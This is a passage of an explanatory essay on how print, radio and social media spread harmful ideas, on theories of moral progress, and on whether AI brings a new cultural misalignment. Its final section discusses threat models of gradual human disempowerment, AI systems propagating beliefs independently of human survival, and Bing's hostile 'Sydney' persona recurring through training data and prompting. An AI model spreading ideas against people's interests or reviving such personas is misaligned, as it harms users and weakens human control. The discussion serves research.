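Before Heinrich Kramer published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487, the idea that witches belonged to a conspiracy led by the Devil had circulated mainly among theologians and inquisitors. Kramer explained it to town magistrates and told them how to interrogate and convict suspects. Printers eventually produced 28 editions, at a time when most books had only one.

In 2024 a group of sociologists tested whether the book helped spread the trials. They compared 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 onwards. About a quarter of the cities held at least one witch trial. For each year, the sociologists counted the editions of the book printed in the previous ten years. When that number was about 2.8 instead of the average of 1.1, a city's odds of holding its first trial were 30 per cent higher. The effect was delayed, perhaps because magistrates needed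 time to read and discuss the book.

This result depends entirely on timing, because the number of recent editions in any year was the same for every city. Anything else that made trials more likely in the same decades could have produced it. Distance is a better test, because cities near a press probably received more copies, but the researchers found that distance made no difference, which they explain by saying that books travel well. Printers may also have reissued the book because readers were already worried about witches. The researchers counter that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, but printers also sold books in distant towns, so the demand could have come from elsewhere.

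The evidence that cities influenced one another is stronger. A city was more likely to hold its first trial if others nearby had recently prosecuted witches, or if it had many trading partners. Magistrates seem to have waited to see what their neighbours did before acting on what they read. Cities in the Hanseatic League, an alliance of merchant towns, had 82 per cent lower odds of starting trials, though they also lay farther from the presses and the religious wars. Print probably helped the conspiracy theory displace milder beliefs about village magic, but trials still depended on officials who were willing to act.

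The printing press also spread much that was useful. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with a press by 1500 grew 60 percentage points more over the next century than similar cities without one. Cheap books gave more people a reason to learn to read. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print also helped science, because astronomers in different countries could work from identical tables and correct the errors in them.

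Printing helped both astronomers and witch-hunters by giving them identical copies of texts. Astronomers could find errors in a printed table by comparing its predictions with the sky, but magistrates who followed Kramer's advice had no such check. They tortured suspects until they confessed, and the confessions seemed to prove that Kramer was right.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 Hutu extremists took over Rwanda's government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died in about three months. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called for their extermination and told listeners that nobody would punish the killers. An international tribunal later convicted two radio journalists and a newspaper journalist of inciting genocide. According to Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, these were the first such convictions of journalists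 by an international court since the Nuremberg trials, where judges convicted the publisher Julius Streicher.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much the broadcasts mattered by using Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals in some villages but not in others nearby. If the hills affect violence only through reception, villages with a signal should otherwise resemble those without one. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all.

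When the share of a village with RTLM reception rose by one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points, participation in the genocide rose by 12 to 13 per cent. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 of the participants, or 10 per cent. In his data, 77,000 people took part as members or accomplices of militias. He attributes 22,000 of these to the station, 6,000 through reception in their own villages and 16,000 through reception in neighbouring ones. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described local leaders going from place to place to recruit them.

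The main objection is that reception is a poor measure of listening. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) points out that 34 per cent of households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception. Farmers elsewhere in Africa carried radios to their fields, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes where the signal was better. People also listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told others what he had heard.

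Danning also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. Given two villages chosen at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly predicts which had more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent without it.

These criticisms make the figure of 51,000 unreliable, but they do not show that the broadcasts had no effect. If people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups differed less in exposure than the data indicate, and the comparison would tend to understate radio's effect. A real but modest effect can also improve predictions only slightly when villages differ in many other ways. Danning's stronger point is that another researcher, Hollie Nyseth Brehm, found no significant link between reception and the level of killing when she compared larger districts. The sociologist and political scientists who interviewed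 perpetrators mostly found that people the perpetrators knew had drawn them into the violence.

Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about nine in ten participants would have taken part without RTLM. The state and its militias had planned the killing, and the station helped them recruit.

### German radio before and after 1933

Germany is a better test of whether a medium favours some ideas over others, because control of its radio changed hands. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse access to radio. Around 1929 the democratic government began broadcasting political news in its own favour, and Nazi support then grew more slowly where access was better. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, radio began to carry Nazi propaganda, and in the election five weeks later access to radio helped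 the Nazis.

The technology and the listeners were nearly the same in both periods, so neither can explain the reversal. Unlike Yanagizawa-Drott, Adena and colleagues could use records of radio subscriptions, as Danning notes, to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners.

Once the Nazis were in power, their radio broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in some places, most of all where antisemitism had long been common. Where antisemitism had been rare, the broadcasts made people less likely to denounce Jews. This supports Hugo Mercier's view that people judge what they hear against what they already believe, but it is not very reassuring, because propaganda can recruit informers in some towns even if it repels people in others.

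### Users who would pay for a platform to disappear

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, tested whether students' heavy, voluntary use of TikTok and Instagram shows that they benefit from it. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money each would need, or would pay, for several ways of giving up a platform for four weeks. Some of the offers were real, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

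| Who gives up the platform | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, while others on campus are also asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students on campus | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first row compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else stays, so the $55 a student demands to quit alone doesn't show that TikTok makes students better off. The average user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok. If life on that campus is valued at $0, life on TikTok is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. It therefore makes sense for each student to use TikTok, even though the average user would be better off if nobody on campus had it.

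Students who did not use TikTok would pay even more to get rid of it. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists report that, among users who wished a platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Hardly anyone wanted to get rid of the maps app that the researchers included for comparison.

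Students disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. By the money measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. When asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it, so the size of the trap is uncertain, particularly for TikTok. Wanting a month's break is also different from wanting a platform never to have existed. The students may not resemble other users, and some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

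Still, the experiment shows how a product can spread widely without benefiting most of the people who adopt it, even if they fully understand their situation. This also gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. X, for example, does not show full threads to people without an account.

### Violence and mental health

The best evidence linking social media to violence comes from internet and Facebook outages. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany after large numbers of them arrived in 2015. When hostile posts about refugees became more common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in similar towns with few. This difference shrank during outages. An outage does not change how residents feel about refugees, so the posts themselves probably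 contributed to the attacks.

The effect of social media, like that of German radio, depends on what people already believe. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the Russian network VK increased ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before it arrived. Better communication also doesn't always lead to more violence. Danning cites studies in which mobile phone coverage was associated with more collective violence in Africa but fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq.

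Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare surveys of students' mental health at 775 colleges before and after the site arrived. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, which would leave the average student worse off than about 53 per cent of students without Facebook. Most of this happened before Facebook had a feed, so ranking by engagement cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think students became unhappier because they compared themselves with others.

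Experiments that pay people to leave social media also find small effects. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks, which improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 American election, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations, and people who left Instagram by 0.04.

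But such experiments cannot measure a platform's full effect if Bursztyn and colleagues are right. A person who quits alone may feel better for scrolling less and worse for missing out, and still lives among people the platform has changed. The study of Facebook's arrival captures more of these effects because whole colleges got access together. But Facebook was much simpler then, so nobody has a good estimate of how social media as a whole now affects people.

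### Whether ranking changes political attitudes

Ranking a feed gives a company control over which ideas people see. For three months around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In a related experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed more than 23,000 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources, and again found no effect on polarisation.

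These strong experiments count against the idea that a few months of a ranked feed turns moderate people into extremists, but they do not show that ranking has no influence. The newest-first feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, so it was not simply a healthier version of the usual one. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made its normal ranking look less harmful than it was. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years.

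In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment that changed the position of only those posts most likely to cause hostility. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic acts. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about the same amount in the second. American attitudes had previously taken about three years to change by that much. The experiment did not show how long the change would last, and it included only people willing to install the extension.

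Another experiment on X helps explain why turning off a ranked feed may do so little. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. If this is typical, the 2020 experiments measured the effect of removing ranking after it had changed whom people followed.

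Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's permission or help to reorder feeds, but they could do so only for people who volunteered. A platform's owner can reorder every user's feed at once without telling them. In this respect, a ranked feed is more like German radio than the printing press. A sixteenth-century printer could choose what to print but did not control other presses, and readers could choose among books from different printers.

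### How long it took to respond

In all three cases, effective resistance came long after the harm began. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer published a major attack on witch-hunting, 76 years after Kramer's book. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest, argued in 1631 that torture would make anyone confess. Both relied on print, so the press eventually helped discredit the trials, but courts kept executing people for witchcraft into the eighteenth century.

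Radio gave people less chance to reply than print did because so few people controlled it. The Nazis made listening to foreign stations a crime in 1939. The Rwandan station RTLM broadcast until rebels defeated the government in July 1994, and the tribunal did not convict its founders until 2003.

In 2026, 22 years after Facebook opened, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. There had been a verdict in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict*, 2026).

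In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that 47 states had claims, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counted 29 in the deal that a federal judge approved. In October the company also settled with a teenager during a trial over depression and eating disorders, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). The Los Angeles jury ruled only on what had harmed one young woman, and settlements do not establish cause. The cases also concern children, whereas most of the experiments studied adults.

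Governments have moved faster to restrict children's access to phones and social media than to regulate how platforms rank posts. Bursztyn and colleagues report that by early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia restricted phones in schools, and Australia had banned social media accounts for children under 16. These rules apply to many children at once, so a child who stays off social media is less likely to be the only one. The European Union requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but users generally have to choose it themselves. Companies have little reason to encourage them, since people in the 2020 experiment spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without the ranking.

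## Whether long-run progress shows that culture tracks human interests

Governments were slow to respond to the harms of print, radio and social media, yet by most measures people's lives have improved greatly over the past two centuries. Optimists take this improvement as evidence that culture serves human interests in the long run.

### How much life has improved

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
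|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, worldwide | about 30 years in 1800 | about 73 years |
| Children who die before age five, worldwide | about 43 per cent in 1800 | under 4 per cent |
| People in extreme poverty, worldwide | about three quarters in 1820 | about one in ten |
| Murders per 100,000 people a year, Europe | about 35 in 1300 | about 3 |
| Slavery | legal in much of the world in 1800 | illegal in every country |

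The first three rows use estimates from Our World in Data, a research organisation in Oxford. The early figures involve guesswork because few countries kept records. The murder rates come from the philosopher Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016).

Life expectancy has risen because adults live longer as well as because fewer children die. If 43 per cent of children died at about age one and life expectancy was 30, the survivors lived to about 52 on average. If survivors had still died at that age when child mortality fell to 4 per cent, life expectancy would have risen only to 50. Longer adult lives account for the other 23 years of the rise to 73.

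Huemer also cites estimates that killings accounted for 10 to 30 per cent of deaths in small stateless societies. The estimates come from seven living societies and sixteen archaeological sites, which may not be typical. The fall in murder in Europe is harder to dispute because it rests on centuries of legal records. His forecast for democracy has held up less well. He counted no genuine democracies in 1800, found them in about half of all countries by 2011, and expected the rest to become democratic. In 2024 the research institute V-Dem counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies.

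### Reason, security and wealth

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker credits the decline of violence to causes including stronger states, trade and a growing habit of reasoning impartially about other people's interests. Huemer gives reason the largest role. Attitudes to war, slavery, torture, colonies and votes for women all changed in the same direction, over centuries and in nearly every country. He thinks this is too consistent to be a coincidence, and that people are gradually discovering moral truths much as they discovered truths about the planets. Genes and traditions incline people to favour their own group, so a belief in human equality seems to him to result from overcoming that bias.

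The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give security a larger role. In their theory, people evolved to distrust outsiders when they see signs of danger, such as disease or violent competition, and to widen their moral concern when the danger recedes. In *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, they also argue that evolution can entrench unjustified norms, in reply to conservatives who say that dropping old norms is reckless because cultural evolution produced them.

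Huemer rejects explanations of this kind. He argues that humans lived in poor societies for nearly all of their history, so evolution had no chance to prepare them for rich ones. But Buchanan and Powell need only suppose that some times and places were safer than others. Huemer's better objection is that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but still oppressed everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the spread of liberal values depends more on a society's overall wealth than on the wealth of its individual members. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that countries adopt these values as they grow richer, even though rich people within a country do not hold them more than poor people do. He argues that moral learning should spread worldwide, so it cannot explain much of the difference between countries at any one time. He also argues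 that moral learning should be unpredictable, because a rational person who expected to oppose slavery later would oppose it already. This last test is too strict for real people, who give up old opinions slowly. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues that the liberal shift is better explained without moral truths that exist independently of human minds.

What changed people's values matters more here than whether such truths exist. If people changed their values because of arguments, they can steer their culture, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But values that came from wealth or safety could disappear if the wealth or safety did.

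### A short run of gains in a long history

Nearly all the gains in health and income came in the last 250 years, or about 2 per cent of the time since farming began. In 2013 the psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson compared records from hunter-gatherers with those from past farming and urban societies, and found that around half of all children had died before adulthood in both groups. Farming increased the population and at first made people shorter, but for thousands of years it did little to reduce child deaths.

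Communities competed throughout that time, so competition alone cannot explain why health improved so late. The improvement came with vaccines, sewers, fertiliser and cheap energy. This is good evidence that some modern institutions can improve health, but it only weakly supports the claim that culture usually benefits its carriers. Science may have had to build on everything that came before it, as an optimist could reply, but the more than 400 generations of farmers who lived before the gains did not benefit from them.

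The evidence on war is also weaker than the evidence on murder. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over 500 years. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports their finding that wars with more than 50,000 deaths begin at random, at a steady average rate. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so any period without one looks safer than it was. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average death toll is about three times the recorded average.

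In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. If world wars broke out at random, once a century on average, a gap of 80 years would occur 45 per cent of the time, and peace would have to last 300 years before such a gap became unlikely (under 5 per cent). But if the risk had halved in 1945, the chance of an 80-year gap would be 67 per cent, which is not very different. The record therefore cannot show that the risk of war has stayed the same either, so Cirillo and Taleb go too far when they say that it has not fallen.

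Higher incomes may not have made people much happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that Americans as a whole had not grown happier as the country grew richer. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that people are more satisfied in rich countries than in poor ones, and that satisfaction had risen with income in Japan and much of Europe. Easterlin answered that such gains fade over longer periods. He and his colleagues found no clear rise in satisfaction in China between 1990 and 2010, although average consumption had roughly quadrupled.

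Neither side can compare the present with 1750, because nobody carried out such surveys then. Surveys also leave out everyone who died young. At the death rates of 1800, parents of five children could expect to lose two of them, and it is hard to believe that the fall in child deaths since then has done nothing for parents' wellbeing.

### Judging the past by present values

A 2021 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog separates the question of what would count as moral progress from the question of whether it has happened. People usually answer the first question with values they learned from the culture they are judging.

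Even if values changed at random, people would see progress in their history, because more recent generations would tend to share more of their values. Suppose a society takes one of two positions on each of ten moral questions, and each position has a one in four chance of reversing in any century. People today would agree with their ancestors of five centuries ago on about five of the ten questions, of two centuries ago on about six, and of one century ago on seven or eight.

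Huemer accepts that judging a culture by its own values cannot show that it has improved. He relies instead on how well the changes fit together, since random reversals would be unlikely to produce a consistent set of values based on equal respect. Gains in health mostly avoid the problem of judging a culture by its own values, because parents in societies with very different values have wanted their children to live.

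### Whether slavery was bound to end

Huemer says that slavery ended because it was unjust. The Columbia University historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was very unlikely given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. People had enslaved one another throughout recorded history. Enslaved people resisted constantly, and critics such as the sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged particular abuses. But before the late eighteenth century nobody had organised a movement to end slavery everywhere.

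Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable, though this is a common economic explanation for its end. Many economic historians think British slavery would have thrived through the nineteenth century if Parliament had not abolished the slave trade in 1807. Machines might eventually have replaced field workers, but slaveholders also exploited people as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual captives. Brown sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the twentieth century.

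Brown thinks the least likely step toward abolition was the creation of a movement. Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* describes his view that the American Revolution brought together dormant ideas, and that abolition offered Britons a way to restore their moral standing. Once slavery had become a political issue, each generation fought over it again, and abolition became far more likely. Most people in Britain could also oppose slavery by signing a petition, without giving anything up.

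Brown admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. He also thinks historians have not settled how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution, which began in the same country at about the same time. But he firmly rejects the idea that wealth makes people humane, because the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. This is evidence against Hanson's explanation, but it is weaker than it seems because even those nations were poor by today's standards.

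Brown's history also weakens Huemer's argument from consistency. The campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, and the American civil rights movement later made gay rights more likely. If each success helped produce the next, the successes are not separate discoveries of the same truth, and all of them may depend on one fortunate beginning. As with Salganik's songs, a single history cannot show whether these causes would have succeeded anyway.

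Enslaved people had wanted freedom all along, so abolition served their interests. It also harmed others because, as Brown notes, European governments later used their opposition to slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa.

### Governments that needed their people

Governments might also have come to treat people better without anyone becoming wiser or kinder. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his account, freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be the best way to make an economy grow, and a ruler who relies on human soldiers must persuade them to obey.

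This explanation fits the timing of many reforms. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war that had depended on the work or military service of millions.

But being needed is not enough to ensure good treatment. Caribbean planters depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them atrociously. The Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe in the fourteenth century. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, while in much of eastern Europe landlords later tightened their control over peasants. Duvenaud cites North Korea as a state whose people have almost no say, yet the state relies on their labour and on a huge conscript army. His explanation works better if states treat people well only when they need something that force cannot easily extract, such as skilled work, or when people are free to leave.

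Duvenaud's explanation predicts that states will treat their people worse if they can get money without relying on them, and political scientists have looked for this effect in countries with oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic.

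It also predicts that people will lose protection when they stop being useful. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. Pensioners can vote, however, and workers expect to grow old, so this is only a partial counterexample.

### Hanson's case that culture is decaying

Duvenaud also cites Hanson, who thinks that shared norms began to go wrong during the period that optimists celebrate. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he told Ivan about four conditions that he thinks have worsened.

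| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures at most, and one global elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed weak cultures | Cultures rarely die, and differences in fertility act slowly |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubled in about a thousand years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
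| Drift in norms | People tried to keep their customs | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

Variety matters because one success can make up for many failures. If each culture has a 90 per cent chance of adopting a ruinous norm, the chance that at least one in a hundred independent cultures avoids it is over 99.99 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single world culture.

Hanson worries about norms that individuals cannot easily vary, such as those on marriage, work and children. His example is payment for organs, which almost every country forbids, so people have little chance to compare the results of allowing and forbidding it. He does not think that technology or business practice is in trouble, because people can test new methods quickly and copy the ones that work.

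Hanson's account of the past is too favourable. He says that neighbours quickly replaced a peasant culture that went wrong, but evidence from New Guinea suggests that this took centuries. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in the conditions that he considers healthy. Activists, whom he blames for much of today's drift, then helped to end the practice within about a generation.

### Low fertility as evidence of decay

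Hanson calls falling fertility the strongest sign of the problem in *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and now have a little over two. In many countries the figure is well below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about two thirds the size of the last, and eight billion people would become one billion in five generations. Meanwhile, the Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in about 290 years. Hanson calls this kind of projection naive, but thinks it likelier than any other specific scenario.

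Other writers accept that fertility is falling but doubt that drift is the cause. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that economists would have expected smaller families anyway, so the decline is not evidence of a cultural fault. The blog On Memetics (2024) blames ideas that win converts but leave their carriers with fewer children, which would be a result of selection rather than a lack of it. A reader of another Overcoming Bias post pointed out that random drift has no consistent direction, whereas fertility has fallen almost everywhere. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that some drift is predictable, because people freed from hunger and war return to habits that suited their foraging ancestors. This answer makes his theory harder to distinguish from the view that people simply want different things once they are rich and safe.

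The larger objection is that Hanson counts births instead of measuring how well people live. In Cato Unbound's *When It Comes to Fertility, How Can All Other Things Ever Be Equal?* (2011), the historian Matthew Connelly asks who would want a society that maximised fertility at the expense of liberty, prosperity and health. A reader of Overcoming Bias noted that millions of people risk their lives to join the culture Hanson thinks is failing.

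Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve anything needs those descendants to exist. He accepts that life is good now, but fears that a shrinking population would stop innovating and that less liberal groups would replace today's societies. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why this would be a problem for humanity, since selection normally works by one culture replacing another. Hanson answers that people value things about their culture that would be lost, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to resist its replacement by Christianity.

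This is a good reason to care about fertility, since future welfare depends on survival, but it doesn't make survival a measure of present welfare. The argument also assumes that a culture survives only through its members' descendants. But the celibate Shakers lasted by recruiting outsiders, and liberal societies may likewise win over children raised among the Amish.

The forecast about innovation is weaker still. Hanson uses a model by the economist Charles Jones, but Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Jones as saying that its results "are not a forecast". Boyd and Richerson think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson accepted that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubted that it would arrive in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reasonably considers this doubt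 too pessimistic.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People learned by reasoning | Humane values spread to poor countries by argument and survive hard times |
| Security widened moral concern | Those values retreat when people feel threatened and recover afterwards |
| States needed their people | Treatment worsens when a state no longer needs them, even if it is rich and safe |
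| Shared norms are drifting | Norms become harmful in several unrelated ways, and isolated cultures avoid the damage |

Germany after 1929 fits the second prediction better than the first. An educated country with a strong liberal tradition turned to the Nazis during an economic collapse. Other democracies survived the same depression, however, so this case alone doesn't settle which prediction is right.

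Iran is a difficult case for Hanson's argument. Its fertility fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two by the early 2000s, under a government hostile to Western culture. Schooling, better child survival and an official family planning programme are more likely causes than imitation of a global elite. To support his argument, Hanson would need to identify a harmful change in norms that wealth, contraception and the cost of raising children do not explain.

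Duvenaud's explanation is the hardest to test, because most people who have lived in rich, safe countries have also been useful to their governments. Qatar comes closest to an exception. Its citizens are about a tenth of the population, and the state depends mainly on gas and migrant labour. It gives citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs but little political power. It treats migrants much worse, even though it needs their work far more.

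## Whether AI brings a new misalignment or intensifies an old one

Duvenaud thinks governments have treated people well because they needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, similarly argues that ideas have always needed people to carry them. The paper makes two claims about AI and culture, and either could be true without the other. The intensification claim is that AI will find and personalise exploitative content faster than people can develop defences. The novelty claim is that AI systems can make, choose and pass on ideas themselves, so the need to keep people alive would no longer limit how harmful an idea can become.

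AI could intensify an old misalignment by extending the search for persuasive messages that companies already carry out with A/B tests. A language model could write a different message for each reader and revise it after each reply. Kulveit and colleagues expect such searches to produce more compelling conspiracy theories and more polarising political stories. They also expect people to have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam and online radicalisation that took decades to spread.

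The outcome also depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose a new kind of harmful content appears every 20 years and people take ten years to learn to resist it. They are then exposed half the time. If AI brings a new kind every two years and learning still takes ten, they face an average of five at once. But if AI also cuts the learning time to one year, they are again exposed half the time. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI would strengthen harmful incentives but also people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate. He thinks it is unclear which effect will be stronger.

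The argument that AI brings a new misalignment is that it could take over cultural work that earlier technologies left to people. Printing presses copied ideas and cameras recorded them, but people still thought of the ideas, judged them and acted on them. Kulveit and colleagues call AI the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in all these roles. The tract that inspired Hong Xiuquan could outlast its readers, but it could not answer their objections or adapt itself to the next reader. If AI systems take over such work, ideas that are easy for them to process and repeat will have an advantage, whether or not people benefit.

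### Spreading an idea without risking the spreader

Suppose each follower of a deadly belief wins four converts a year but lives for only two months after joining. Each follower then wins about 0.67 converts before dying, so the belief dies out. If 1,000 people hold it at the start, about 3,000 people will ever hold it. Suppose instead that 1,000 AI systems promote the same belief, each winning four converts a year. Even if no convert recruits anyone else, the systems win 4,000 converts every year, because the converts' deaths do not reduce the number of AI systems.

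If each human carrier of a belief wins *c* converts a year for *t* years, the belief grows only while *ct* is greater than 1. If each AI system passes the belief to *a* other systems a year and runs for *s* years, the belief grows among machines whenever *as* is greater than 1. A belief that kills people lowers *t*, but *t* doesn't affect whether the belief grows among machines. Kulveit compares this to a virus that spreads mainly in one species and occasionally infects another. Natural selection does little to limit how deadly the virus is to the second species.

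The calculation ignores the fact that people still maintain the hardware and make the replacement parts, as a reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out. A belief that killed enough of those people would lower *s* as well. Human deaths drop out of the calculation completely only if AI systems can run and replace themselves without human help. Until then, a belief promoted by AI can survive the deaths of its followers only if some people remain to keep the machines going.

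Kulveit's two early examples are both minor. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* describes how Google's AI began suggesting in May 2024 that people add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks would have tasted the recipe and rejected it. Kulveit says the article had entered training data, but a system that cites an article may have found it by searching the web.

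The other example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users provoked its outbursts and posted them, newspapers reported them, and the reports became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues write that a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave in the same way. Given the part that users and journalists played, *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that the training loop spread Sydney and humans did not. AI companies also now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from reappearing. In both examples, an idea passed from AI to people and back, rather than spreading among AI systems alone.

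Kulveit considers a repeat of the Xhosa disaster less likely than the rise of ideas that persuade people to pay for AI systems to spread those ideas. Suppose it costs $50 in computing to win a follower, who gives $100 to the cause before losing interest. That donation pays to win two more followers, or four if computing costs halve. The movement can therefore grow even if followers recruit nobody themselves and gain nothing from it.

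Such an idea still depends on living followers with money to give, so the survival bound applies, although they can become poor and unhappy within it. The method is also old, since churches have long used donations to pay missionaries. AI would make recruiting much cheaper, so the danger Kulveit considers most likely is mainly an intensification of an old misalignment.

Duvenaud sees an early sign of disempowerment in what happened when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025. So many users had become attached to the model that the company gave in to their protests. Nobody had planned for people to campaign for a piece of software. Duvenaud accepts that the episode was not itself disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted.

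### Whether a paying audience can keep culture human

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, partly agrees that AI brings a new misalignment. He accepts that cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint will lapse once AI makes human labour obsolete. But he expects people to go on owning most of the wealth, so they would still be the paying audience even if AI systems produced nearly all the films, books and arguments. There would be little demand for an ideology that called for human extinction. He also expects people whom AI exploits to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish.

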